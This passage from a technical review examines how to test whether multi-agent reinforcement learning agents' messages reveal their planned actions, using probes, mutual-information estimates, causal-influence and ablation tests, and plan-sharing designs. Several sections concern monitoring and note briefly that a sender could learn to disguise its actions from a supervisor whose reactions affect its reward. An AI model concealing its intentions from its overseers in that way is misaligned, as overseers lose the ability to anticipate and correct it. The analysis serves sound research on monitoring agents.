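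The other risk is that the probe learns to work out the move itself. Suppose a message contains only the positions of the sender and both goals. A probe with a hidden layer can calculate which goal is nearer and so predict the move, even though the message contains nothing about the sender's choice. A control task may not detect this, because "go to the nearer goal" is much simpler to learn than a list of random labels, and a probe too small to memorise the list could still learn the rule. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted inputs, reduces the risk. The observation-only probe is a more direct check, because it can learn the same rule without the message.

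That comparison can also mislead, because each loss shows at most how well one particular probe did, and the difference between them can be too high or too low. If the observation is a large image and the message a short vector, the observation-only probe may fail to find the goals in the image. Adding the message then improves the prediction, because the sender's network has already extracted the goals. Li and colleagues' predators could easily produce a positive score in this way, even though the true value is zero. A tester should therefore make the observation-only probe as strong as possible, ideally by giving it the same kind of network as the sender and plenty of data, and see whether the message's apparent contribution shrinks.

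### Estimates that come out too high

In a finite log, messages and actions nearly always appear somewhat related, even if they aren't. When Lowe and colleagues replaced their agents' messages with random ones, speaker consistency was 0.001 nats with two actions, 0.008 with four and 0.016 with eight. A standard approximation for this bias is (k − 1)(l − 1) / 2N nats, for k messages, l actions and N recorded pairs. For their 1,000 test games, it gives 0.0015, 0.0075 and 0.03. The last figure is too high, possibly because the agents rarely used some of the eight actions.

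Those errors are negligible compared with the scores for the real messages, but they may not be in a small log. With 60 message-action pairs, six distinct messages and two possible actions, the expected score for unrelated messages is about 0.06 bits.

Buscemi and colleagues accounted for the bias by shuffling messages between runs. They reduced each received message to the number that appeared in it most often, kept the five most common of these numbers as categories, and grouped the rest together. They computed the mutual information between these categories and the receiver's action, then recomputed it for 300 shuffles. Because the shuffled data have the same bias as the real data, the bias can't explain a real score that is clearly higher than the shuffled ones. In repeated games, they kept each run's messages together when shuffling because rounds within a run resemble each other, and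 shuffling them individually would have made chance agreement look rarer than it is.

In one-shot games where agents sent numbers as messages, the test found a significant link in 21 of the 60 testable combinations of model, game and personalities. It found none in 53 combinations when a random number generator supplied the numbers. Random messages contain few repeated numbers, so most of them fell into the leftover category, which could have hidden a real effect. The researchers therefore repeated the test after sorting messages into four equal groups by average value. Random numbers then gave 3 significant results out of 53, about what chance would produce, compared with 28 out of 117 for numbers the models wrote. A tester could use the same procedure for senders by substituting the sender's own next action.

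Counting does not work for long vectors. If no two messages are identical, each is followed by only one recorded action, so messages appear to predict actions perfectly. The tester then has to use a probe and held-out episodes. Zhang and Emu point out that sample size limits even the lower bounds obtained this way. They cite David McAllester and Karl Stratos, who proved in 2020 that a guaranteed lower bound that holds for every distribution can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of samples.

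A message can carry at most 2.32 bits about a choice among five moves, however long the vector, and a modest log is enough to establish that a message carries that much. But a plan of 20 such moves could contain up to 46 bits. Without assumptions about the data, guaranteeing that a message held all of them would take roughly 2⁴⁶ samples, or 70 trillion. Testers who want to know about whole plans do better to predict a few features, such as the final goal or when the agent turns.

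### Rare actions

In one ten-round snowdrift game from Buscemi and colleagues, the selfish agent sent ten 5s in every round and defected in nine of them. A probe that always predicted defection would be 90% accurate, even though the unchanging message carried no information. A probe's accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common action. This kind of test cannot work when the sender always takes the same action, because there is no variation to predict, and Buscemi and colleagues excluded such cases from their counts.

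The opposite mistake is to dismiss a useful warning. Suppose that an agent takes a dangerous action in 100 of 10,000 steps, and that a certain symbol precedes 80 of those but also 495 harmless steps. Predicting danger whenever the symbol appears is right 94.9% of the time, while never predicting danger is right 99% of the time but catches no dangerous actions. Mutual information is a better measure here, but it is still unimpressive, at about 0.027 bits out of a possible 0.081. A supervisor would learn more from knowing that the symbol precedes 80% of the dangerous actions, and that a dangerous action follows 14% of the symbol's appearances. Whether that is good enough depends on how much effort it takes to check an alarm and how much harm a missed dangerous action does.

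### New partners and new settings

A probe trained on a message log learns the code that one sender uses with the partners in that log. Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020), in *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, studied how codes depend on who talks to whom. Groups of ten agents played a game in pairs. One agent in each pair sent one of four signals, then both chose among four actions and scored if their actions matched. In some groups, each agent played only with its two neighbours in a ring, while in others every agent played with all the others.

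Speaker consistency was higher in the ring. In a further experiment with random networks it fell as the average number of partners rose, levelling off at about five. But agents in rings also developed local dialects, and the same agent could use one vocabulary as a speaker and a different one as a listener. When everyone played with everyone, the group came close to a single shared code. A probe trained on one pair from a ring would probably do well on that pair and badly on a pair from the other side. In the fully connected group it should transfer better, but would have a weaker link to work with. Reward gives no warning of the problem, since the agents in rings scored highest. (These were small networks in a very simple game, and whether language models behave similarly is a separate question.)

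Testers can check for this by training the probe on episodes from some pairings and testing it on episodes from others. If accuracy drops, they still have to find out why. The sender may use a different code with the new partner, or it may use the same code but change its plan more often because the new partner gets in its way. In the second case, the probe should still be able to predict the next action but not the tenth.

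Changing the layout can expose another kind of failure. If the upper goal is the nearer one in every recorded episode, the logs will be identical whether a symbol means "upper" or "nearer", and the probe will be equally accurate in either case. In a layout where the upper goal is farther away, the probe will still predict the sender's goal correctly under one meaning, but will predict the wrong goal under the other.

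## Changing or removing messages in trained agents

Testers can find out whether messages had any effect by changing or removing them and keeping everything else the same. Recorded messages and actions can't show this.

### Messages with no effect

The matrix games of Lowe and colleagues show how badly a log can mislead. Two agents see the payoffs each would get from every combination of actions. One agent sends a symbol, the other replies with a symbol, and then both act at the same time. Neither remembers earlier rounds. In the smallest games, each agent has two actions and four symbols.

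When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, most agents settled on one action, and speaker consistency was close to zero. The researchers then drew new payoffs for every round. An agent could no longer predict its partner's action from past rounds, so a message announcing that action should have been useful. Speaker consistency rose, and in one pair the researchers plotted, one agent's symbols clearly indicated its next action.

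To check whether the symbols mattered, they trained new agents with scrambled messages. Throughout training, they replaced each message with a random symbol before the agents saw it, so nothing an agent sent could affect its partner. In two other versions, they changed the network instead. One left the message outputs at their random starting values, and the other gave each agent separate networks for messages and actions. The table shows speaker consistency in nats over the last 10,000 games of training.

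| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Untrained message outputs | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages made almost no difference. Reward also barely changed, averaging 1.42 in the two-action games with scrambled messages and 1.43 without scrambling. The agents had therefore learned to announce their actions for some reason other than higher reward.

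The link arose because an agent's messages and actions came from the same hidden layers, with a separate linear layer on top for each. A linear layer can only add up weighted inputs, so the hidden layers have to sort the games by the action each game calls for. The message layer receives the same values, so even with random weights it is likely to favour different symbols for different groups of games. When the researchers plotted the last hidden layer's activity for 100 games, the games separated by action, but they did not in a separate message network.

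The untrained message outputs support this explanation, since they produced most of the link between messages and actions in the smaller games and the highest score of all with eight actions. Using separate networks for messages and actions removed nearly all of the link. With four actions, speaker consistency was still 0.124, well above the 0.008 for random messages, but some link is unsurprising because both networks see the same payoffs. The pattern also held in repeated two-action games, where agents remembered the last five rounds and learned with a different algorithm. Speaker consistency in those games was 0.169 with the normal setup, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks.

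### What an observer can learn from an unused message

A speaker consistency of 0.202 nats is about 0.29 bits, roughly the information an observer would get from a sender whose message matched its move 80% of the time. Someone with only the message log could therefore predict these agents' actions much better than chance, even though their partners made almost no use of the messages. The probes showed that the messages were largely redundant for anyone who could see the payoffs, so the partners had little to gain from them.

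For monitoring, an unused message has one attraction. If the partner doesn't respond to it, the sender gains nothing by using it to mislead.

But nothing in training preserves the link, because it is only a by-product. If a partner relied on the code, a sender that drifted away from it would lose reward, and training would tend to correct the drift. As it is, an engineer who split the network for unrelated reasons could destroy the link without changing the team's reward, so a supervisor who relied on it would get no warning. The symbols may also differ between training runs, because they depend partly on random starting weights. A supervisor would therefore have to retest the messages after every update. And if the supervisor's reaction ever affected the sender's reward, the sender would have an incentive to disguise its actions.

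Lowe and colleagues conjecture that the same thing could happen wherever messages and actions share layers, which is a common design. They don't claim that it happens often.

### Measuring influence on the receiver

One earlier measure of listening is instantaneous coordination, which Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues used in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's next action, calculated over the whole log. Lowe and colleagues treat a positive score as sufficient evidence of listening. That seems too generous, since a layout that affects both agents can also produce a positive score.

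The measure can also miss listening completely. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the receiver always picks the best response. The best response to "first action" is sometimes the first action and sometimes the second, depending on the payoffs. Over many random games, each response follows each message equally often, so the score is zero even though the receiver relies on every message.

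Lowe and colleagues' alternative, the causal influence of communication, avoids both problems by comparing messages within a single game:

1. Set up a game and hold fixed everything the receiver sees apart from the message.
2. For each possible symbol, read from the sender's policy how likely it is to send that symbol in this game.
3. Give the receiver each symbol in turn and read from its policy how likely it is to take each action.
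4. Compute the mutual information between symbol and action from these probabilities.
5. Repeat for many games and take the average.

Say the sender is equally likely to send 0 or 1, and the receiver moves up with probability 0.9 after a 0 and 0.1 after a 1. The influence is then 0.37 nats, out of a possible 0.69. The influence is zero if the receiver moves up with the same probability after either symbol. For receivers with a memory, Jaques and colleagues point out that the tester must also hold the internal state fixed, or earlier events could cause the difference.

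In the published results, the lowest value is for messages with no effect and equals the natural logarithm of the number of symbols, which is 1.386 for four symbols, 1.792 for six and 2.303 for ten. The algorithm as printed gives zero for such messages, so the published figures seem to include a constant offset.

| Actions | Floor | Average influence | Games within 2% of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
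| 2 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

If the offset is constant, subtracting it leaves an average influence of 0.022 nats in the two-action games, about a ninth of the speaker consistency. Inspecting the network's weights would not have revealed how small this influence was, because the weights on the message inputs were about as large as those on the payoffs.

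The measure has a weakness of its own, because it weights each symbol by how likely the sender is to send it. If the sender in the example above sent 0 in 99% of cases, the influence would fall from 0.37 to 0.017 nats, although the receiver would react to a 1 exactly as before. If a sender always sends the same symbol in a given situation, the measure is zero, however strongly the receiver would react to a different one. This weakness probably doesn't explain the two-action results, since the messages there were fairly random (entropy of 1.116 nats out of a possible 1.386) and scrambling them didn't hurt performance. But many deployed policies always choose their most likely output, and testers should weight all symbols equally when measuring them.

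The one-step version also covers only the receiver's next action. Peters and colleagues describe an extension that measures how much uncertainty about the receiver's action falls when the messages are added to its history. This extension compares predictions instead of swapping messages, so it shows causal influence only if the recorded history includes everything else that could affect both the messages and the action.

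### Rewarding agents for influence

Jaques and colleagues used influence to train agents. Five agents collected apples in two simple video games, each for its own reward. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them are left, so greedy picking ruins the supply. At every step, each agent sent a symbol that the others received one step later. For each other agent j, the part of the network that chose the symbol earned

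D[ p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ],

where m is the symbol, sⱼ is what agent j observes, aⱼ is its next action, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The second distribution is an average over the symbols the sender might have sent. A symbol that leaves the receiver's behaviour unchanged therefore earns nothing. Averaged over symbols, the reward equals the mutual information between symbol and action in that situation, which is what Lowe and colleagues' algorithm computes.

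*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that agents earn this kind of reward for influencing others whether or not anyone benefits. Jaques and colleagues argue that manipulation is less of a danger when agents influence each other through messages. The receiver chooses its actions to collect apples and earns nothing for being influenced, so it should learn to ignore messages that don't help it. In Cleanup, the best results came when the part of the network that produces messages got no reward for apples.

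For most of training, agents with the influence reward collected more apples than agents with the same channel but no such reward. Their speaker consistency was also higher. Both groups had shared layers, so the by-product that Lowe and colleagues found can't alone explain the difference, though it may have contributed to both scores. Symbols about the location of apples could also have earned the influence reward. The closer tie between these agents' symbols and their own actions may therefore depend on the games.

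Influence was rare. It exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of steps, and symbols and receivers' next actions showed high instantaneous coordination only in those steps. This result is partly circular, because the researchers selected the steps in which the symbol had shifted the action, but a high score also requires the same symbol to go with the same action from one step to the next. For a tester, this means an average close to zero can hide a few moments when the message determines what happens. The same is true of Lowe and colleagues' results, where influence was more than 2% above the floor in about a tenth of the two-action games.

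Agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more. Over 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the symbols carried useful information. But training may simply have gone better in some runs, producing agents that were better at both listening and collecting apples. Jaques and colleagues also caution that their agents met repeatedly, so a sender that misled others would have lost influence over them, a penalty that doesn't exist in a single encounter.

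### Why setting messages to zero can mislead

A more common test is to turn off communication and see whether the team does worse. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, measures positive listening by how much reward rises when communication is turned on. These tests can produce both false positives and false negatives.

They can find a use for messages that contain nothing. Agents often receive a symbol as a list with a single 1 in it, so a list of all zeros is something they never saw in training. As Lowe and colleagues warn, a network may fail on such an input simply because it is unfamiliar. (Their own definition of positive listening uses an all-zero message for comparison. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls it a relatively weak demand and proposes a stricter version.)

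Tests that change or remove messages can also fail to detect that agents use them. Hill and colleagues fixed every message at 0 in their trained grid agents, but 0 is one of the two messages the agents ordinarily send. The receiver therefore still got the right message whenever the sender would have sent a 0 anyway. Success fell from 89.4% to 88.6% when both agents could see the whole grid, and from 31.89% to 30.26% when they could not. Hill and colleagues conclude that the agents actively used the messages, but the figures are too close to establish that without knowing the sampling error. Reliably distinguishing 89.4% from 88.6% would take roughly 12,000 independent episodes in each condition. If the difference is real, it could be small either because the messages matter little or because 0 was often the right message.

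Lowe and colleagues recommend comparing teams trained from scratch with and without a channel. This avoids giving agents unfamiliar inputs, but adding a channel also makes the network bigger. Lazaridou and Baroni note in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) that the extra capacity could help agents learn even if they never communicate. Training with scrambled messages is a better control because the network stays the same size and still receives ordinary symbols.

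Retraining a team without a channel shows whether it needs messages to do well at the task, but a supervisor usually wants to know whether the team already in operation relies on them. A team that never had a channel may have learned another habit that works just as well. A tester can check the existing team with a mismatched-message test, which gives the receiver a genuine message from a different case, so the input looks normal and only its content is wrong.

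### Tests in larger tasks

Three more recent studies found that receivers did depend on messages. Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, trained pairs of agents on two games in which they could not see each other. In a version of Pong, the agents had to keep two balls from hitting a wall. In Collectors, they had to reach targets before a countdown ran out.

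At each step, the researchers replaced the received message with every other possible message and recorded the largest change in the receiver's action probabilities. This measure avoids the weighting problem described above, because a rare symbol counts as much as a common one. However, it can pick up reactions to symbols the sender would never use in that situation.

They then replaced messages with noise at the steps where this sensitivity was high, at the steps where it was low, or at every step. The table shows the average number of steps the agents lasted with one-symbol messages.

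| Where the noise was | Pong | Collectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 844.0 | 231.1 |
| Low-sensitivity steps | 803.1 | 256.4 |
| High-sensitivity steps | 443.9 | 47.0 |
| All steps | 460.4 | 47.0 |

(For Collectors, the paper's text gives a fall from 272.7 to 38.2 instead.) Noise did nearly all its damage at steps where the receiver was sensitive to the message, which fits Jaques and colleagues' finding that influence is concentrated in a few moments. In Collectors with four-symbol messages, the timing of the noise made almost no difference, with results of 84.9 steps for noise at low-sensitivity steps and 83.4 for noise at high-sensitivity steps, but those agents had learned the game less well to begin with.

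With noise, the Collectors agents did worse than agents trained without a communication channel. The size of the drop in performance therefore shows how heavily the trained agents relied on messages, but it overstates how much the game required messages.

*Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) tested large teams of agents that had to find their way through mazes without colliding. Before each move, neighbouring agents exchange messages over four rounds. Each message contains a learned summary and the sender's current "intent", which is a provisional choice of action that starts out random and changes from round to round. The researchers altered the messages but let each agent go on updating its own intent as usual.

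Leaving out the summary did little harm. Leaving out the intent, or sending only the random starting intent in every round, sharply reduced success in large teams. The test with the starting intent is more informative, because the receivers still got something that looked like an intent but was out of date. Shuffling whole messages between agents also did damage, so the receivers depended on getting messages that fit their own surroundings. Vyaltsev and colleagues note that such tests measure what the trained policies rely on, and that agents retrained without the intent might have coped.

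But a receiver can depend on messages that contain no plan. In *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025) trained one agent to search a four-by-four grid for a buried reward that only the other agent could see. The second agent stayed in place and earned nothing. It still learned to send useful messages, because a separate objective trained both agents to produce messages from which their observations could be reconstructed. Performance dropped significantly when the researchers replaced the messages with random ones or set them to zero. The receiver therefore used the messages, but they could not have revealed what the sender would do next, because the sender had only a single dummy action.

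None of these studies compared shared with separate networks, so they do not replicate Lowe and colleagues' main result. They also do not show how much of the link between a sender's messages and its own actions in larger tasks is a by-product of sharing a network.

### When the message changes what the sender does

Suppose that, on the grid, the sender usually ends up at the lower goal after sending 0 and at the upper goal after sending 1. A 0 may mean "I'm going to the lower goal". But the sender may instead have been undecided when it sent the 0, and gone to the lower goal only because the message prompted its teammate to head for the upper one. The log would look the same in both cases.

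A tester can separate the two cases by delivering a 1 when the sender has sent a 0. If the sender had already chosen the lower goal, it should still head there, at least until it finds its teammate in the way. If it was going to take whatever was left, it should end up at the upper goal. That second result would not prove that the sender had no plan, because it may have sent the 0 to move its teammate out of the way.

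The one-step message delay on Hill and colleagues' grid also helps, because the teammate's response can't affect the action the sender takes in the meantime. Speaker consistency for that action avoids this problem, but scores for actions five or ten steps later don't, and a tester needs those later scores to learn about plans. Wolff and colleagues, for example, used both agents' messages to predict which target each agent would be moving towards five steps later. With one-symbol messages, they were right 79% of the time. Agents can exchange several messages in five steps, so they may have chosen some of those targets after sending the messages that predicted them.

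A message can affect its sender directly. Nunley (2026), in *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents*, evolved pairs of simple agents that had to reach the right kind of cover before a predator struck. Only one agent in each pair received a warning of which cover was safe, and each agent heard its own calls as well as its partner's. Nunley identified three main strategies among the 112 agents that evolved to survive every attack. He then stopped the agents from hearing their own calls.

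| Strategy | Agents | Survival score without hearing own calls |
|---|---|---|
| Call after reaching safety | 44 | 0.90 |
| Call during the threat, without needing to hear the call | 25 | 0.73 |
| Call during the threat and depend on hearing the call | 22 | 0.40 |

All three groups had scored 1.0 when they could hear every call. Blocking their partners' calls instead of their own reduced all three to about 0.58, so the groups' scores differed only when the agents couldn't hear their own calls. Nunley had grouped the agents partly by how much they depended on their own calls in single-agent tests, so the ranking is more a check on that grouping than an independent finding, but it does show that the dependence mattered in the full task.

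A log of calls and movements could show a strong link between the two in all three groups, but the link would mean something different in each. Agents in the first group called after they had reached cover, so they were reporting something they had already done. In the last group, the call helped to keep the escape going. It would reliably predict what those agents did next, but only while they could hear it.

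## Systems that send plans to teammates

In most of the experiments so far, training determined what the messages were about, and testers had to work it out afterwards. Engineers can instead build agents whose messages summarise what the sender expects to do, so an observer knows what the messages are supposed to contain. But the sender's forecast may be wrong, and even a good forecast may stop being true once teammates respond to it.

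### How an agent makes a plan message

A driver's turn signal tells other drivers what the car is about to do, not what its driver can see. Kim, Park and Sung (2021), in *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this comparison to introduce a method they call intention sharing. At each time step, every agent does the following:

1. It takes its observation o and the messages m that its teammates sent one step earlier, and chooses an action a.
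2. A small network, f₁, predicts from o what the teammates will do. Call this prediction b.
3. A second network, f₂, predicts how the observation will change, which gives an imagined next observation o′ = o + f₂(o, a, b).
4. The agent feeds o′ into its own policy to get an imagined next action, a′ = π(o′, m).
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has a path of, say, five steps. The first step is real and the others are imagined.
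6. It compresses the path into a message and sends it.

The compression uses attention, a weighted average whose weights the network works out afresh each time:

message = Σₕ αₕ vₕ, with αₕ proportional to exp(q · kₕ / √d).

Here vₕ and kₕ are learned summaries of step h of the path, q is a learned summary of the messages just received, and d is the length of q. A step gets a large weight when its kₕ lines up with q, so the messages an agent receives affect which part of its plan it sends back. In a game where predators chase prey, each message is five numbers long.

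Kim and colleagues train the two predictors by comparing f₁'s output with the teammates' actual actions and f₂'s output with the actual change in the observation. They train the attention module on reward, through the message's effect on all the agents' policies.

*Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) describes MACI, a 2020 system whose agents sent imagined paths before Kim and colleagues' agents did. Neighbouring agents in MACI exchange these paths over several rounds before acting. Unlike Kim and colleagues' agents, they don't predict what their teammates will do.

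Intention sharing beat the other methods in tests on predator-prey, a navigation task and a traffic junction. Its advantage was clearest in a game with four predators, where two were needed to make a capture. Intention sharing did better there than agents without communication, while three methods that learned messages from past and current observations did not.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came simply from looking ahead. Predators that fed their imagined paths into their own policies but sent nothing did worse than predators that shared their paths. When the four predators compressed the paths they sent with a plain average instead of attention, they did only about as well as predators that didn't communicate.

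### How much of the message is about the future

The attention weights give a rough idea of what these messages contain. The table shows the average weight on each step in games with three predators.

| | Current step | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators see everything | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Predators see only nearby teammates | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

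Equal weights would be 0.20. The current step gets about a third of the total in both games, and by the time teammates read the message, the sender has already taken that step's action. A message built to carry a plan therefore also reports what the sender sees and what it has just done. (The weights are an imperfect guide, because a step with a small weight can still dominate the sum if its numbers are large.)

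A probe could predict the sender's next move from such a message using only the part that describes the current situation. Tests of these systems therefore need the observation-only baseline as much as tests of learned codes do.

### Plan messages on the grid

Hill and colleagues adapted the method to their two-goal grid. Their agents imagine three steps instead of five, and each step is an internal state (a list of 64 numbers) instead of an observation. The agents have no separate network for predicting the teammate. They apply attention within the imagined path, without a query from the teammate's messages, and encode the result as eight symbols, each with eight possible values.

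The researchers compared these agents with one-bit agents and with agents that had no channel. All of them could see no farther than two cells, and each episode lasted at most 200 steps. The table shows how often the team succeeded.

| Grid | No messages | One learned bit | Plan message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

Plan messages clearly went with much better teamwork. It is less clear that the plans were the reason.

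The agents trained without messages succeeded in 0.0% of episodes, which is worse than random movement would achieve. If two agents wandered at random on a 10 × 10 grid, the chance of finding them on different goals at any given step would be 2 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 0.02%. Over 200 steps, they would succeed in roughly 3% of episodes. The training without messages therefore probably failed. An agent that sees two cells in every direction can sweep the grid in a few dozen moves, so two silent agents have plenty of time to find both goals. The 0.0% result doesn't show that the task requires communication.

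The messages also differ in size. Eight symbols with eight values each can carry 8 × log₂ 8 = 24 bits. Three imagined moves take about 7 bits, and a position on the 15 × 15 grid takes about 7.8, so one 24-bit message has room for the moves, the sender's own position and the position of one goal. The goal's position might be the most valuable part for a teammate that can see only two cells away. Hill and colleagues' *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* did not test agents that sent percepts (what they saw) in messages of the same size.

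One result supports the plan-message design: a bigger channel wasn't enough on its own. When the one-bit agents were given longer messages, training got above 1% success only with a single symbol of two or three values. Something about the plan-message design makes a 24-bit channel learnable, which might be the imagined path or the extra layers and attention. A good control would keep the whole network and replace the imagined path with three copies of the current internal state. If success stayed near 99.9%, the imagined path would not be the reason for it.

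(The comparison may have been uneven in another way. The paper's main text describes agents that receive absolute coordinates, while an appendix reports that one-bit agents never learned when given absolute coordinates.)

### Whether the imagined path is a forecast

Nothing in the training Hill and colleagues report makes the module's imagined states match real ones. They describe the module as learning how the environment changes, but the only loss they report is the reinforcement-learning loss, which favors whatever helps the team score. Their list of settings includes weights for the critic's loss and the message's loss, but none for prediction error. The "future states" could therefore be further processing of the current observation into any form that helps the teammate. A tester could check this by encoding the agent's actual observation three steps later and comparing it with the third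 imagined state.

The sampling can also make an agent's message differ from its action. At each step, the agent draws its real action and the first action of its imagined path separately, using the same probabilities from its policy. Suppose the agent is halfway between the two goals and equally likely to go up or down. Half the time it will imagine going one way and go the other.

So for a reader who knows the sender's inputs (its recent observations and the last message it received), the plan message adds no information about the action the sender is taking. A teammate doesn't know those inputs, so it can still learn a lot from the message. But when the situation leaves the choice open, the message can't reveal which action the sender chose, and that is when a message about intention would be most useful. If the trained policy is nearly always sure of its next move, the action the agent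 takes will rarely differ from the first action it imagined, and the problem won't matter much in practice. Making the agent take the first action it imagined would remove the problem. Kim and colleagues' design already avoids it, because the imagined path begins with the action the agent takes.

Hill and colleagues did not compare the plan messages with the paths their agents then took, and they did not report what happens to a trained team when someone replaces its plan messages. The success rates therefore don't show whether the messages are accurate or how heavily the receivers depend on them.

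### What the one-bit messages did

Hill and colleagues did run such tests on the one-bit agents, on a 6 × 6 grid where both agents could see everything. They published how often each agent took each action after receiving a 0 and after receiving a 1. If the two messages are equally common, these frequencies imply that the mutual information between the message and the receiver's action is about 0.025 bits for the first agent and about 0.009 bits for the second, out of a possible 1 bit. About two thirds of the first agent's 0.025 bits comes from a single action, moving up.

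This small amount of information is consistent with the small effect of fixing every message at 0, which lowered success only from 89.4% to 88.6%. Neither result proves that the bit was useless, since it may have mattered a great deal in only a few steps. Both results also concern the receiver, so they don't show what the bit revealed about the sender's next move.

### When both cars wait

An agent may send an accurate plan message and then do something else because its teammates' messages give it a reason to change its plan. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest*, give the example of two cars that reach a crossroads together. Both signal "wait". When each learns that the other is going to wait, both switch to "move" and collide.

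Liu and colleagues call this "message deceiving", although neither car misleads the other on purpose. The cars observe o₁ and o₂, choose provisional actions π(o₁) and π(o₂), and exchange them. Each car then chooses again, with the other's provisional action as an extra input. A mismatch occurs whenever a car's second choice differs from its first, and it does harm when the new pair of actions is worse than the old one.

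To see how this affects an observer, consider a simplified version in which each car signals "wait" or "move" with equal probability, independently of the other, and then does the opposite of what the other car signalled.

| Signals | What the cars do |
|---|---|
| One "wait", one "move" | Both do what they signalled |
| Both "wait" | Both move and collide |
| Both "move" | Both wait |

Each car does what it signalled exactly half the time, so its signal carries zero bits about its own action, while the other car's signal carries one full bit about that action. A probe trained only on each sender's own messages would do no better than chance, but one trained on both cars' messages would be right every time. Testers should therefore give their probes the messages a sender receives as well as the ones it sends.

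An agent is often right to change its plan. In one predator-prey episode that Kim and colleagues plotted, two predators first planned to go left. After the first messages arrived, one kept its plan and the other switched to prey near the centre. That predator's first message would be wrong if scored as a prediction, but the exchange worked as intended for the team because the two predators no longer headed for the same prey.

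Kim and colleagues acknowledge that imagined and true paths can differ, especially at the start of an episode, when no messages have arrived. They expect the gap to shrink as agents coordinate, but they didn't measure it. Part of the gap arises because an agent imagining its path assumes that the messages it last received will stay the same at every future step. The researchers tried predicting future messages instead, but this caused larger errors.

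More rounds of messages before each move can help agents agree, but they don't guarantee it. In the path-finding system of Vyaltsev and colleagues, neighbours exchange provisional choices over four rounds. If each agent then samples its final action separately, the actions are independent given the information the agents have. So if two neighbours each still have a 50% chance of entering the same cell after the last round, both will enter it a quarter of the time. The rounds prevent this only if they leave at least one agent nearly certain to stay out of the cell.

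### Letting plans flow one way

Liu and colleagues address this problem by letting only one agent in each pair see the other's plan. The leader chooses an action, sends it to the follower, and keeps to it for that step. The follower sees the leader's choice before choosing its own action. At the crossroads, the leader signals "wait" and waits, and the follower moves.

With more than two agents, the best choice of who leads whom changes with the situation, so the system chooses again at every step. An attention module estimates how much each agent's decision depends on each of the others. The agent on which the others depend most becomes the first leader. The system then adds the remaining agents one at a time. If an agent depends most on an existing member of a tree, it joins below that member. Otherwise, the system starts a new tree with its own leader. The result is a set of trees, hence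 "forest". Decisions pass from the top of each tree to the bottom, while all agents still share what they observe.

Liu and colleagues tested this with eight predators that had to work in pairs to catch prey. A successful catch earned 10 points, and an attempt by a lone predator brought a penalty. The leader-follower agents learned the task at every penalty level, but Liu and colleagues' version of Kim and colleagues' intention sharing failed. In this game, a follower attempts a catch only when it has information that its leader is attempting one too. The leader-follower method also won more often than the alternatives on four difficult maps of the video game StarCraft II.

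Other comparisons suggest that the direction of the messages matters, as well as the learned forest. A fixed line, in which each agent passes its decision to the next, also solved the predator task when the penalty was high, and it learned faster at first. Two versions that let agents revise their decisions after hearing each other's did worse on StarCraft. Liu and colleagues infer from the win rates that mismatches are widespread, but they give no count.

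The main drawback is that agents have to decide one after another, so a deep tree delays action. Designers can cap the depth by moving agents from the lower levels up to new leaders, but if the cap is too low, hardly any agents receive a plan and the original problem returns. The system also has to learn the forest, and Liu and colleagues note that their training method can't guarantee the best one.

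Someone monitoring the agents can expect a leader's message to match its action, because the leader has already decided, but the message covers only the current step. At the next step, the forest may change and every agent chooses again. Agents at the bottom of a tree have no followers, so they don't send their decisions to anyone. A message sent just before the action also leaves little time to intervene.

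### How far ahead to look

Designers of plan messages have to choose how many steps to include. A longer plan gives teammates more warning, but more of it will turn out to be wrong.

Yang, Cao and Sartoretti (2023) studied this choice in *Intent-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Informative Path Planning*, using agents that map something like pollution. Each agent can travel only a limited distance and shares its measurements. The agents often change their routes as the map fills in.

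An agent first samples eight possible routes from its own policy, assuming the other agents stay where they are. It then fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, to positions on those routes and sends the other agents the mean and covariance, which describe roughly where it will be and how spread out the possibilities are. One variant fits the Gaussian to every position on the sampled routes, and the other fits it only to the end points. The table shows the uncertainty remaining in the important areas of the map, so lower is better.

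| Positions per sampled route | All positions | End points only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.65 | 11.55 |
| 6 | 8.43 | 12.53 |
| 9 | 8.92 | 12.61 |

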